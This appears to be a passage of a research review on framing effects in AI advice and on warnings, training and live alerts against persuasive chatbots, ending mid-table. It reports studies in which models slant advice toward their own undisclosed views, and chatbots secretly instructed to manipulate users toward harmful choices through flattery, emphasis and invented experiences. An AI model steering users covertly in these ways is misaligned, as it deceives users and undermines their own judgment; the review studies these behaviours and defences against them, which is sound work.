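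An adviser also can't assume that a balanced description has no effect. In the basketball experiment, students who read both percentages gave the player higher ratings overall than students who read only one. They had also received an estimate of typical performance, which may partly explain the higher ratings. But Leong and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving both descriptions led to relatively favorable judgments.

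The policy scholars Donald Schön and Martin Rein proposed examining frames instead of trying to remove them, an approach they called frame reflection. Bermúdez describes a similar process for people who agree on the facts of a dispute but frame them differently. Each person first steps back from the dispute to notice their own frame, then imagines seeing the issue through the other. They try to hold both frames in mind at once, identify the reasons each one supplies, and compare those reasons. A supporter of the pipeline might notice that they had been thinking only about energy, imagine how the project looks to someone whose family has already lost land, and ask whether energy independence would justify another loss.

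Bermúdez acknowledges that nobody has directly studied these skills as ways of handling frames. He relies on related abilities, such as that of therapy patients who learn to replace "I am worthless" with "there is a feeling of worthlessness". The explanation and highlighting that Baumer and colleagues tested mainly help with the first step, noticing the frame. A person who understands both sides can still be torn, so the process may end without a decision. Sher and McKenzie note that the leading formal models of choice don't cover how people reconcile conflicting values, because they assume that this has already happened.

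Frame reflection has an important advantage over a balanced summary because users can bring up considerations that the adviser left out. They should also be better able to explain their decision, since they have compared the reasons themselves. But an adviser who leads the exercise can still steer it by choosing which frames to suggest.

### What this means for rules and training

A rule for advisers needs a standard of correctness that someone can check. When an adviser gives a survival rate, the rule could require it to add the mortality rate and the usual figure for comparable treatments. For the pipeline, the rule could require the adviser to say which considerations it had selected and to ask the user what else mattered. A regulator could confirm that the adviser had done this, but deciding whether the selection was fair would require a political judgment.

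Training does not need such a standard, because a teacher can show people how to look for other descriptions without deciding which is best. But people may learn to ignore wording altogether. In the imaginary hospital, a patient who did so would estimate a one-half chance that her operation was one of the safer ones, whichever rate she heard. She would be consistent, but she would have ignored a real clue. A trainer who measured success only by the framing gap would count this as an improvement.

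People who notice a frame do not necessarily reject it. In the first experiment by Holmes and colleagues, the framing gap was 42 percentage points among people who did not name the sentences about girls and boys as an influence, and 22 points among those who did. But when the sentences compared groups with no stereotype about math, such as Montanans and Wyomingites, noticing the sentences' influence did not reduce the effect. People apparently discounted the implication when they had a reason to distrust it. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to notice the sentences, so other differences between people who noticed and people who didn't could be responsible.

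A useful lesson would therefore teach patients to ask "compared with what?" as well as "how many die?" The answer would tell them what the surgeon only hinted at. Researchers could test such training more fairly by first telling everyone the typical figure. Any framing gap that remained could not be due to guesses about what is typical, so trainers could try to reduce it without teaching people to ignore the hints in a surgeon's wording.

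## Do AI advisers frame their users, and can they be made to stop?

AI advisers frame information for their users, and users do the same for AI advisers. When a probability is framed as a chance of success or of failure, a developer can remove nearly all of the frame's effect on a model's advice by stating both chances together. Nobody has shown that a comparable fix works for what an adviser emphasizes. Most of the evidence concerns what models write, and only a few experiments have measured what people decide after reading it.

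### Framing in a conversation with a machine

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had a chatbot put classic decision problems to 1,648 people. Framing problems went to 548 of them, and the other 1,100 got tests of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current arrangement. The researchers fixed the wording of each problem, so the experiment shows how people respond to frames in a chat, not which frames an AI system would choose.

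Before the decision, the chatbot asked about an unrelated subject such as music. In the simple version, people answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop. In the complex version, they compared artists whose details depended on one another. The second artist performed twice as many shows as the first, and the third earned half as much per show as the first. People also had to remember the fourth artist's details for later. They found this version much more mentally demanding.

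None of the three framing problems showed a significant effect after the simple conversation, but two did after the complex one. On a version of the disease problem, the effect, measured by Cohen's *h* (a measure of the difference between two proportions), rose from 0.205 to 0.730. If choices centered on an even split, those values would correspond to framing gaps of about 10 and 36 percentage points. On a choice between driving and public transit, where the frame was a reminder about the environment, the effect rose from 0.225 to 0.567. Describing a restaurant's distance in minutes instead of miles had no significant effect after either conversation. Status quo bias was about equally strong after both.

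The increase is less certain than it looks. Spread over 12 conditions, 548 people make groups of about 46, and the published margins of error are too narrow for groups of that size. By my reckoning—

a rough one—the rise on the disease problem falls just short of statistical significance, and the rise on the travel problem falls well short. If it is real, it matters for AI advice, because people often reach a decision at the end of a long exchange, when they are already juggling a lot of detail.

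### What happens to a text when a model summarizes it

An adviser that summarizes a text has to decide what to keep. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older language models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 reviews of electronics. Another model then labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 21.86% of cases. Switches between positive and negative were rare, at 4% or less for every model on either kind of text. In addition, 5.94% of summaries drew noticeably more on the beginning of the text than on the middle, which could hide a complaint that comes after the praise.

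These figures describe only the models' output, but a later version of the study also tested people. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, the study had 70 participants, and those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, against 52% for those who read the originals. The 32% is therefore a difference in percentage points.

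That is a large effect for an emphasis frame that users didn't request. However, some of it may come from length, since a summary is shorter than a review and gives readers fewer details to worry about. A comparison with summaries written by people would show how much of the effect comes from the models. Models also don't always make reviews sound better. In the 2025 tests, the most common change to a product review was from positive to neutral.

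### Presentation in medical advice

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, looked for harm from presentation on decisions with right answers. They define rhetorical misalignment as a loss, *R\** − *R*, where *R\** is the average payoff to an ideal reader who makes perfect use of the model's information and *R* is the average payoff to the actual reader. A model could get every fact right and still cause a loss by presenting them badly.

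The researchers recruited 162 people who reported medical training or experience. Participants answered sample questions from the United States medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases, averaged over the models. With GPT-5.1, 25.6% of responses changed from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong. With the worst model, a small variant of Llama, the figures were 15.1% and 6.6%.

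One participant gave up a correct answer about a patient with earwax who reported hearing well. The model had suggested that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant began to worry about missing it. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion. The most common theme in people's explanations, though, was trust in the AI as an authority, which appeared in 58.9% of the cases the researchers coded. Better wording might do little to reduce that deference.

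The experiment can't show how many of the harmful changes came from the wording, because it didn't compare two wordings of the same analysis and some of the analyses were wrong. People who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right. The second figure is more troubling, but the experiment had no group that reconsidered without AI, so some of those people might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

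Cheng and colleagues used simulated readers to test the effect of wording alone. They gave every model the same facts to write up, then had DeepSeek-V3.1 play two readers, one who followed the rules of probability and one prone to human biases. If the two readers chose different answers, the presentation might have caused the difference. The readers disagreed on about 1% of questions when GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text, and on 14.6% when the small Llama-3.1-8B did. When the models also chose which facts to include, disagreement rose to 9.9% for GPT-5.1 and 11.6% for Gemini.

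No people took part in this second test, and a model told to act biased may not resemble a real patient. Still, the pattern suggests that the choice of facts matters more than the wording when the adviser is a strong model. If so, a rule about how to state a probability would leave most of the problem in place.

### Advice that leans toward the model's own view

An adviser can also frame a question by criticizing one side more than the other. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 220 questions that have no correct answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and trust in AI. They forced each of six models to pick a side and treated that side as the model's own position. In new conversations, they then asked the model to argue for a given side, to discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or to advise a user who leaned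 one way and faced the decision in real life.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the model's own side. Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user leans toward the model's side and +1 when the user leans the other way. The average, 2, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, 1, measures the influence of the user's. A model that always sided completely with the user would score 0 on the first measure and 4 on the second.

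When told to argue a side, all six models did it almost perfectly, with an average user influence of 3.87 and almost no trace of their own positions. They followed the user less in discussion and less still in advice, by about half a point on average. Since the models could argue either side on request, the difference does not come from a lack of ability.

| Model | Usual behavior on public policy | Share of replies criticizing the user's position that disclosed the model's own view (discussion, all topics) |
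|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gave no verdict | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Followed the user | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Followed the user | 8% |
| Ministral 14B | Followed the user | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | Pressed its own view | 1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Gave no verdict | 0% |

The model criticized users more often when they disagreed with it. In discussion, its replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16% of the time when the user leaned toward it. Overall, 85% of the critical replies did not mention that the model had a view.

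Part of this may have an innocent explanation. If one side of a software question has better arguments, a model could pick that side and also find more to criticize in the other. The user would still get a one-sided case from an adviser that looked neutral. Pradhan and colleagues did not measure whether users changed their minds, and they had not yet checked the scores against human ratings.

They also tried to remove the slant from the three models whose internal workings they could access. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a request from disagreeing with it, and shifted the model's activity along this pattern while it wrote. In discussion, Qwen's average score went from 1.29 points toward its own side to 1.76 points toward the other side. When the researchers intervened only in conversations where the model disagreed with the user, the replies moved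 toward the user's position.

Pradhan and colleagues suggest that an automatic version could become an early fix. It would remove the adviser's slant by making it more agreeable, so someone with a one-sided view of a pipeline would leave with better arguments for that view.

### How users frame their advisers

A patient who asks an AI system whether to have an operation that kills 10 in 100 people has already framed the question in terms of deaths. If the system's answer depends on that wording, the patient gets their own framing back as expert advice.

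Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, measured this with 240 invented scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The researchers wrote four versions of each scenario, with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome. They stated each chance neutrally, as a chance of success, and as the matching chance of not succeeding, which made 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered each prompt with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", a short explanation and a rating of the risk.

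The recommendation changed between the success and failure wordings in 32.41% of cases. Only 0.63% were direct reversals between yes and no. Most often, a model that was uncertain under the success wording said no under the failure wording. The rate of change ranged from 21.58% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.33% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.40%. Three human raters judged 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced which reply. They rated the replies to the failure wording as making the action sound riskier (3.51 versus 3.24 out of 5) and as pushing the user more firmly toward a course of action. The raters could see a difference in the text, but they were not making the decisions themselves.

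Some sensitivity to a user's wording could be reasonable. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be revealing a worry about it, just as a surgeon's choice of words can carry information. But an adviser could ask whether the user is worried instead of guessing from one phrase.

Models trained to reason step by step do better on some tests. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles with stated payoffs. Reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were hardly affected by whether the choice involved gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to this, more so than the people. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 32.56% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, probably because a model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble, but no calculation settles whether to invest in a friend's startup with a 60%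 chance of success.

The same problem arises with moral questions. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" take an action, such as a hospital overriding a patient's refusal of treatment. Four small models appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time under the "should" wording and 77% under the "should not" wording, with disagreement counted as endorsement. That exaggerates the swing, because disagreeing that someone should not act is different from recommending the act, and human coders found that the method overcounted endorsement by 38%. The coders still confirmed that the instability was real. Commercial models were mostly steadier, but reasoning versions were still vulnerable to more complicated wordings.

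### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested two fixes on three models, using 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. The first fix replaced the user's probability with a sentence that gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure, such as 60% and 40%. The second left the question unchanged and added an instruction to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. They ran every prompt three times to measure how often a model gave different answers to identical wording.

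| Comparison | Recommendation changed | Average rise in risk rating under the failure wording |
|---|---|---|
| Success against failure wording, no fix | 34.20% | 0.363 |
| With the instruction to look past the wording | 22.83% | 0.154 |
| With both probabilities stated | 6.68% | −0.010 |
| Same wording repeated, no fix | 7.12% | Not applicable |

When both probabilities were stated, changing the wording made no more difference than asking the same question again. The instruction removed only about a third of the changes. People show a similar pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to consider other descriptions, which did not help, but seeing both descriptions has made people more consistent.

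However, the first fix works almost by definition. It turns the success and failure versions of a question into the same text, so any remaining disagreement has to come from the model's ordinary variation. The replacement sentence always put success first, so the experiment did not test whether models respond the same way when they read "40% failure" before "60% success". Lawson and colleagues found that the first description can sway people even when the second follows immediately. A real system would also have to recognize probabilities in messy questions, where a user might mention a default rate, a survival rate or a friend's bad experience.

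Giving a model more to read is a less reliable fix. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports 11,519 choices between a safe option and a gamble. With no extra information, the framing gaps ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. Models could then open cards about matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 with four cards, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards and rose to 66 with four. The reductions are also hard to interpret, because most cards favored the safe option and some restated the outcomes in the opposite frame.

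The researchers also tested 198 students. Among those who opened at most one card, the rate of choosing the safe option differed by 19 percentage points between the gain and loss scenarios. But the two kinds of scenario covered different topics, and the gain scenarios always came first, so the wording may not explain the gap.

### Making the model find the second frame

A model can also write the second frame itself. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) applied this idea to stereotypes, where a question might ask which of two people is good at something or which is bad at it. The model gives a first answer, rewrites the question in the opposite frame, drafts a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its answer. On a standard test of social bias, this reduced the difference between frames by 92% and overall bias by 93%, averaged over eight fairly small models. Simpler instructions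 to be fair often reduced bias but left a gap between the frames.

The test favors the method because its scenarios never contain enough information to answer the question. The right response is always "unknown", so a model that becomes more cautious will score well. On open-ended questions about stereotypes, where caution alone does not guarantee a good score, the method helped Llama-3.1-8B less, cutting the difference in harmful replies between frames from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Each answer also takes four calls to the model instead of one. Lim and colleagues measured only the models' output, so it is unknown whether a patient would benefit from advice produced this way.

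Training a model to be consistent can make it more willing to accept a user's frame. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet trained a small Gemma model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, judged which were better, and learned from its own verdicts. The researchers hoped practice in arguing well would improve its moral judgment.

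The trained model became more consistent on new dilemmas. Reversing the order of the options changed its answer in 6.6% of the most ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But on 1,391 posts from people seeking advice, it accepted the writer's framing more often, 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%. A larger model that rescored the same replies found a rise of 4.3 points. This may be partly because the trained model hedged far less, and a direct answer to a loaded question usually accepts the question's assumptions.

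Showing the original model four examples of good answers had a more extreme result. The order of the options changed its answer in only 2.1% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. A developer who tested only for order effects would have considered this a success. These tests also measured only the text of the answers, not what the people who wrote such posts would have done with the advice.

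### What a regulator could enforce now

For numerical equivalence frames, a regulator could already run a useful audit by sending an AI adviser the same question several times with the success wording and several times with the failure wording. The adviser would fail if its advice changed more often between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. In Zhang and colleagues' conversational test, without a fix, the rates were 34.32% between wordings and 7.12% between repeats, a difference that would be easy to detect. The audit would need a separate check on quality, because an adviser that always answered "uncertain" would pass.

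A regulator could also require the adviser to give both figures in its replies, which is stricter than developers' current published rules. But Zhang and colleagues tested a change to the model's input rather than its replies, and none of these experiments compared people's decisions after AI advice with and without the rule. The evidence that the rule would help users comes from studies of printed problems and charts.

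Fixes for emphasis are much cruder. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods on summaries. One splits a text into three parts and gives each an equal share of the summary. That stops the opening from dominating, but a review's single serious warning may deserve more space than this allows. Another makes negative words less likely, which could keep a summary of a neutral interview from sounding grim but could just as easily soften a review that was harsh for good reason.

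A regulator could audit an adviser's emphasis with the method of Pradhan and colleagues, asking about the pipeline once as a supporter and once as an opponent. If the adviser argued against the pipeline both times, it would be steering users, and if it argued for each user's own side, it would be echoing them. The regulator could then require the adviser to disclose any view that shaped its reply. But an adviser could pass by giving both users the same balanced answer while leaving out the people whose land the pipeline would cross, and the audit could not detect the omission.

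## Do warnings, training and live alerts protect people from persuasive AI?

All three can help, at least within a single session. In one pair of experiments, a short warning roughly halved a persuasive chatbot's influence, but in another study warnings did not reduce the influence of biased writing suggestions. A 15-minute lesson on how developers train language models made people somewhat less likely to do what an AI system steered them toward. Live alerts, which name the persuasion technique in a message during the conversation, have had the largest effect. But the most successful alerts were based on the adviser's hidden plan, which a real manipulator would not reveal. None of these experiments retested people later.

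The experiments concern persuasion in general, which includes framing but also flattery, invented facts and repeated requests. Someone could learn to resist these other tactics and still choose differently when "90% survive" becomes "10% die". None of the experiments tested this by comparing two equivalent descriptions. The experiments are more relevant to emphasis frames, since a persuasive adviser usually stresses whatever favors its side.

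### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

In March 2026 *Science Advances* published two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues on AI systems that finish people's sentences. Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* how 2,582 people wrote short essays in an online word processor. Some saw suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. The researchers had set up the suggestions to favor one side of the issue.

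In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. On a five-point scale, those who saw suggestions in favor of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the AI system's arguments as a list before writing had less effect. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Compared with the opinions they had given weeks earlier, those who saw biased suggestions moved toward the AI system's side, while those who wrote alone did not. Most people who saw the suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and denied being influenced by them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

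Williams-Ceci proposes that the suggestions lead people to write the biased view themselves, and that writing it changes what they think. People might adjust their opinion to match their essay, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or find that arguments for one side now come to mind more easily. The experiments were not designed to separate these possibilities. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of the words, yet their opinions shifted too, which complicates all three accounts. A suggestion can still change what someone writes next even if they reject its wording, but rejecting the text evidently gave people little protection.

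In the second experiment, warnings also failed to reduce the shift, whether the researchers told people about the bias before they wrote or immediately afterward.

A warning worked better when the AI system was a chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss a political question with a chatbot that usually argued against their view. Some of them first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can prompt them to manipulate, and that they may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". That last phrase nearly defines an emphasis frame. Without the warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by an estimated 48%, with an uncertainty range of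 37% to 60%.

The benefit looks smaller when measured in points. Orchinik and Rand estimate a pooled reduction of about 2 points, well under half of 8.4. The two estimates weight the topics differently, and opinions moved much more on some topics than on others. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. A 2-point reduction is small for any one person, but the warning is a single paragraph and takes almost no effort to show.

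In their second experiment, with 1,216 people, Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which side the chatbot would argue for. This more specific warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, and the general one reduced it by 3.2. If the extra information adds so little, anyone could write a useful warning without knowing a particular adviser's aim. But each estimate could be off by more than 3 points, so knowing the aim might still help quite a lot.

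General trust in AI fell slightly more among people who read a warning, but the difference was less than a point and could easily be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was targeted. It is a weak sign, because people can keep trusting AI in general while dismissing good arguments from the chatbot they are talking to. None of the chatbots in these experiments gave balanced advice, so the experiments can't show whether the warning would have made people discount that too.

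One plausible reason a warning worked in a chat but failed in a word processor is that arguments in a chat clearly come from the chatbot, so a suspicious user can discount them. A suggestion in a word processor becomes part of the user's own essay, and learning where it came from does not undo having written it. If so, warnings will help least where people use AI to draft their own words. The warning's wording may also have mattered. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes the failed warning as one about misinformation, although Naaman says in the article that he and his colleagues told people the AI would be biased. Someone looking for false statements could easily accept a true but one-sided argument.

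### Labels on AI-written messages

Some governments want to put a duty on the adviser's side instead, by requiring labels on AI-written text. The European Union's AI Act includes such a requirement. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

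The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their support rose as much as that of people who saw no label. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the effect by at most about 2 points. Older readers were the only group clearly less persuaded by messages labeled as AI-written than by those labeled as human-written, with a difference of about 3 points.

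Other experiments have found that labels have a larger effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI than when they were labeled as written by a human, especially a human expert. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that comparing the AI label with no label is probably a better way to judge a labeling law, because under most proposals messages written by people would have no label.

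A label of this kind identifies the author but doesn't disclose that the author wants to change readers' minds or that the message leaves something out. Calling the author an "expert AI model" may even lead readers to trust the message more. Labels that do reveal a motive can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which an AI system promoted sponsored products. Fewer than a quarter of the shoppers noticed the steering, and marking the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce it.

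### Inoculation and its use against AI

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. Inoculation exposes people to weakened examples of a persuasion technique so that they resist it later, just as a vaccine uses a weakened pathogen to prepare the body for the real one. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, explains that people first have to feel a threat, meaning they realize that someone could change their mind, and then practice answering an easy version of the attack. McGuire found that this protected people better than giving them more reasons for what they already believed.

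To inoculate a patient against framing, a teacher might show her a crude advertisement promoting a 90% survival rate, ask what is missing, and have her work out how many patients die. This would give her practice before she meets a surgeon who uses the same frame more skillfully.

Outside AI, the theory has a good record. Researchers ran 90-second videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube ads. About 5.4 million people saw them, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. Komissarov also cites a meta-analysis in which the protection extended to arguments the lesson had not covered, though the effect tends to weaken after about 13 days without a reminder. The effects of the debiasing games lasted longer.

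However, recognizing a technique does not always improve judgment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 7,286 people in total, on inoculation against emotional manipulation. People learned to spot the manipulation, but they got no better at telling true content from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

Komissarov proposes using inoculation to teach people about AI. Students would encounter AI failures in increasingly important tasks and learn when to accept an answer, verify it or ask a human expert. Komissarov predicts that they will move from enthusiasm through disillusionment to more careful trust, and that being fooled once will protect them better than being told that AI makes mistakes. In one of his examples, a student asked an AI system for feedback on a statistical method. The system praised the method but missed a basic design error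 that a classmate saw at once. The student then made a habit of asking what was wrong with an idea before asking for approval, which is a simple way to request a second frame.

Komissarov says this proposal is untested. His evidence comes from a course with 57 students and no comparison group, in which he informally observed his own students while knowing what the theory predicted.

### Playing the part of a language model

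Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, ran a controlled test of a lesson about AI. The lesson, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and has people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose between two acceptable answers to learn which one earns a higher reward. They also see how a model picks up stereotypes and how it can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. LLMimic resembles inoculation in having people produce some persuasive messages themselves, but it mostly explains where the messages come from.

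About half of the experiment's 274 participants did the lesson, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then interacted with a persuasive AI system in one of three settings, knowing that no real money was involved.

| Setting | What the AI system wanted | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | A donation to Save the Children | 76% | 69% |
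| Request for money | A payment, for no particular cause | 32% | 26% |
| Hotel booking | A booking at a hotel it favored | 60% | 45% |
| All settings | | 59% | 48% |

Fan and colleagues report that LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (*p* = .045). The share of people persuaded fell by 11 percentage points, or about one person in nine. Odds are the ratio of people who were persuaded to people who were not, so the 42% doesn't mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. The evidence is also thin, because the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance without the adjustments for people's backgrounds and the setting.

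The effect was not significant within any of the three settings, which is unsurprising with only 34 to 54 people in each group. The hotel group, for instance, would have needed a difference of about 20 points to reach significance. The effect was in the same direction in all three settings.

That consistency has a drawback, because one of the three requests was for a legitimate charity. A lesson that makes people resist every request equally has not taught them to tell good advice from bad. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, but see some signs of discernment. Among people who paid, those who had done the lesson gave more on average than the others to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the system that simply asked for money ($43 against $61). The second comparison is weak evidence because it involves only 11 people in each group.

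It is also unclear what people learned. Those who did the lesson felt they knew more about AI, but neither this feeling nor their trust in AI predicted whether they resisted persuasion. In the hotel setting, they rated the system as more truthful and more persuasive than the other group did, yet followed it less often. This setting is the closest of the three to framing, because the system labeled certain hotels "Featured" and promoted them. Fan and colleagues tested everyone in the same session and call for longer studies.

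### Briefings compared with live alerts

Williams-Ceci suggested that people might need help at the moment they see a biased suggestion. AI Watchdog, built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, offers this kind of help. A cartoon dog beside the chat barks when a separate AI system detects one of five techniques: flattery, favoring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user never raised, and encouraging harmful behavior.

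To test it, the researchers had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a presentation. The chatbot used each technique once per task, and the user had to make a choice after each one. Some people read a briefing on the five techniques beforehand, and some of them also wrote their own example, as inoculation theory recommends. Others got live alerts with a short question to think about. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type a reply before going on.

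| Protection (30 people each) | Steered choices that went the chatbot's way |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a reply | 63.0% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss differed significantly from no protection. The results don't show that alerts work better than briefings, because the gap between 53.7% and 60.0% could easily be chance in groups of 30. The apparent harm from requiring a reply could easily be chance too. Having people write an example did not visibly improve on the briefing alone. This is weak evidence against Komissarov's view that people have to take an active part, and the comparison was just as small.

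One of the choices was a true case of framing. The chatbot described one hotel in two or three warm sentences, as "a boutique gem", and a similar hotel nearby in a single plain sentence. The favored hotel had worse ratings and cost more. Half of the people with no protection (15) chose it, compared with 13% (4) of those with alerts they could dismiss. This is the most direct evidence so far that an alert can weaken an emphasis frame used by an AI adviser. But the hotels came with links to their ratings and prices, so anyone who became suspicious could check. A user who gets an alert while discussing an oil pipeline has nothing so simple to look up.

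The alerts changed what people chose without making them more aware of the techniques. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. People with live alerts flagged no more messages than people with no protection, and afterward they did not rate the techniques as any more common. They may have seen no point in flagging a message that an alert had already marked. Even so, they probably would not have noticed the techniques in their next conversation without alerts.

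The system behind the alerts read only the text of the chat. In the group that could dismiss alerts, it missed about one of the ten planned techniques per person and flagged about four of the other 18 messages. Roughly a third of its alerts were therefore for messages in which the researchers had planned no manipulation. Most of these were probably false alarms, since the two researchers who checked a sample of such messages each found a technique in only 2%. The alerts helped anyway, perhaps because an occasional reminder to think is useful even when it is mistimed. But the results in the table cover only choices that the chatbot had tried to steer, so it is unclear whether the alerts also put people off good suggestions.

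### Alerts that know the adviser's aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested alerts that told users much more. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money, and secretly instructed the chatbot to push them toward something harmful, such as taking big financial risks. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be affecting the user and what hidden aim it might serve.

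People rated how true they thought a statement was before and after the conversation. Without alerts, their ratings moved 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot argued for. With alerts, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. This result is much firmer than those for LLMimic and AI Watchdog. The groups were large, and the true difference is probably between 8 and 16 points.

The test favored the alert system, though, because the system was given the adviser's aim. Before each reply, the chatbot had to write a plan that chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM took its tags from that plan, so it did not have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone and gave up. Two of them labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other. An AI classifier barely agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on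 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

AI Watchdog succeeded using text, but its task was easier. Its researchers had specified which five techniques it should look for, and some were blatant, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread. Smith and colleagues deliberately made their chatbot subtle because people could spot the manipulation in an earlier version themselves.

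The experiment did not test whether alerts make people distrust accurate advice, because everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot. People with alerts rated the chatbot and its advice lower on all ten measures, including how accurate the advice was and how capable the chatbot seemed. That was a sensible response to this chatbot, but someone who had stopped believing anything it wrote would have given similar ratings. To distinguish sensible distrust from blanket distrust, an experimenter would need to give some people an honest adviser and see whether an occasional mistaken alert made them reject its advice.

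It is also unclear which part of DISARM helped people resist persuasion, because the researchers tested the notice, tags, explanations and running summary only as a package. Orchinik and Rand used one paragraph to halve a chatbot's effect, so the opening notice may account for much of the benefit. It is also unknown whether any resistance would have lasted into a later conversation without the alerts, since people gave their final ratings right after a conversation in which the alerts had stayed on.

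Smith and colleagues also classified the 1,927 messages that people with alerts wrote to the chatbot. In 40.5% of them, people just carried on with the conversation. They argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4% and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Only 5.5% of messages asked for another perspective, such as "what are the other ways?" Such a request would produce a second frame, but people seldom made one even when a tag had just shown that the chatbot was pushing them. Smith and colleagues suggest that an interface could help, for example by prompting users to ask for alternatives.

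### A second adviser

These methods differ in what they tell the user, but they differ just as much in what they require of whoever does the telling.

| Method | What the user learns | When | From whom | What must be true of the teller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
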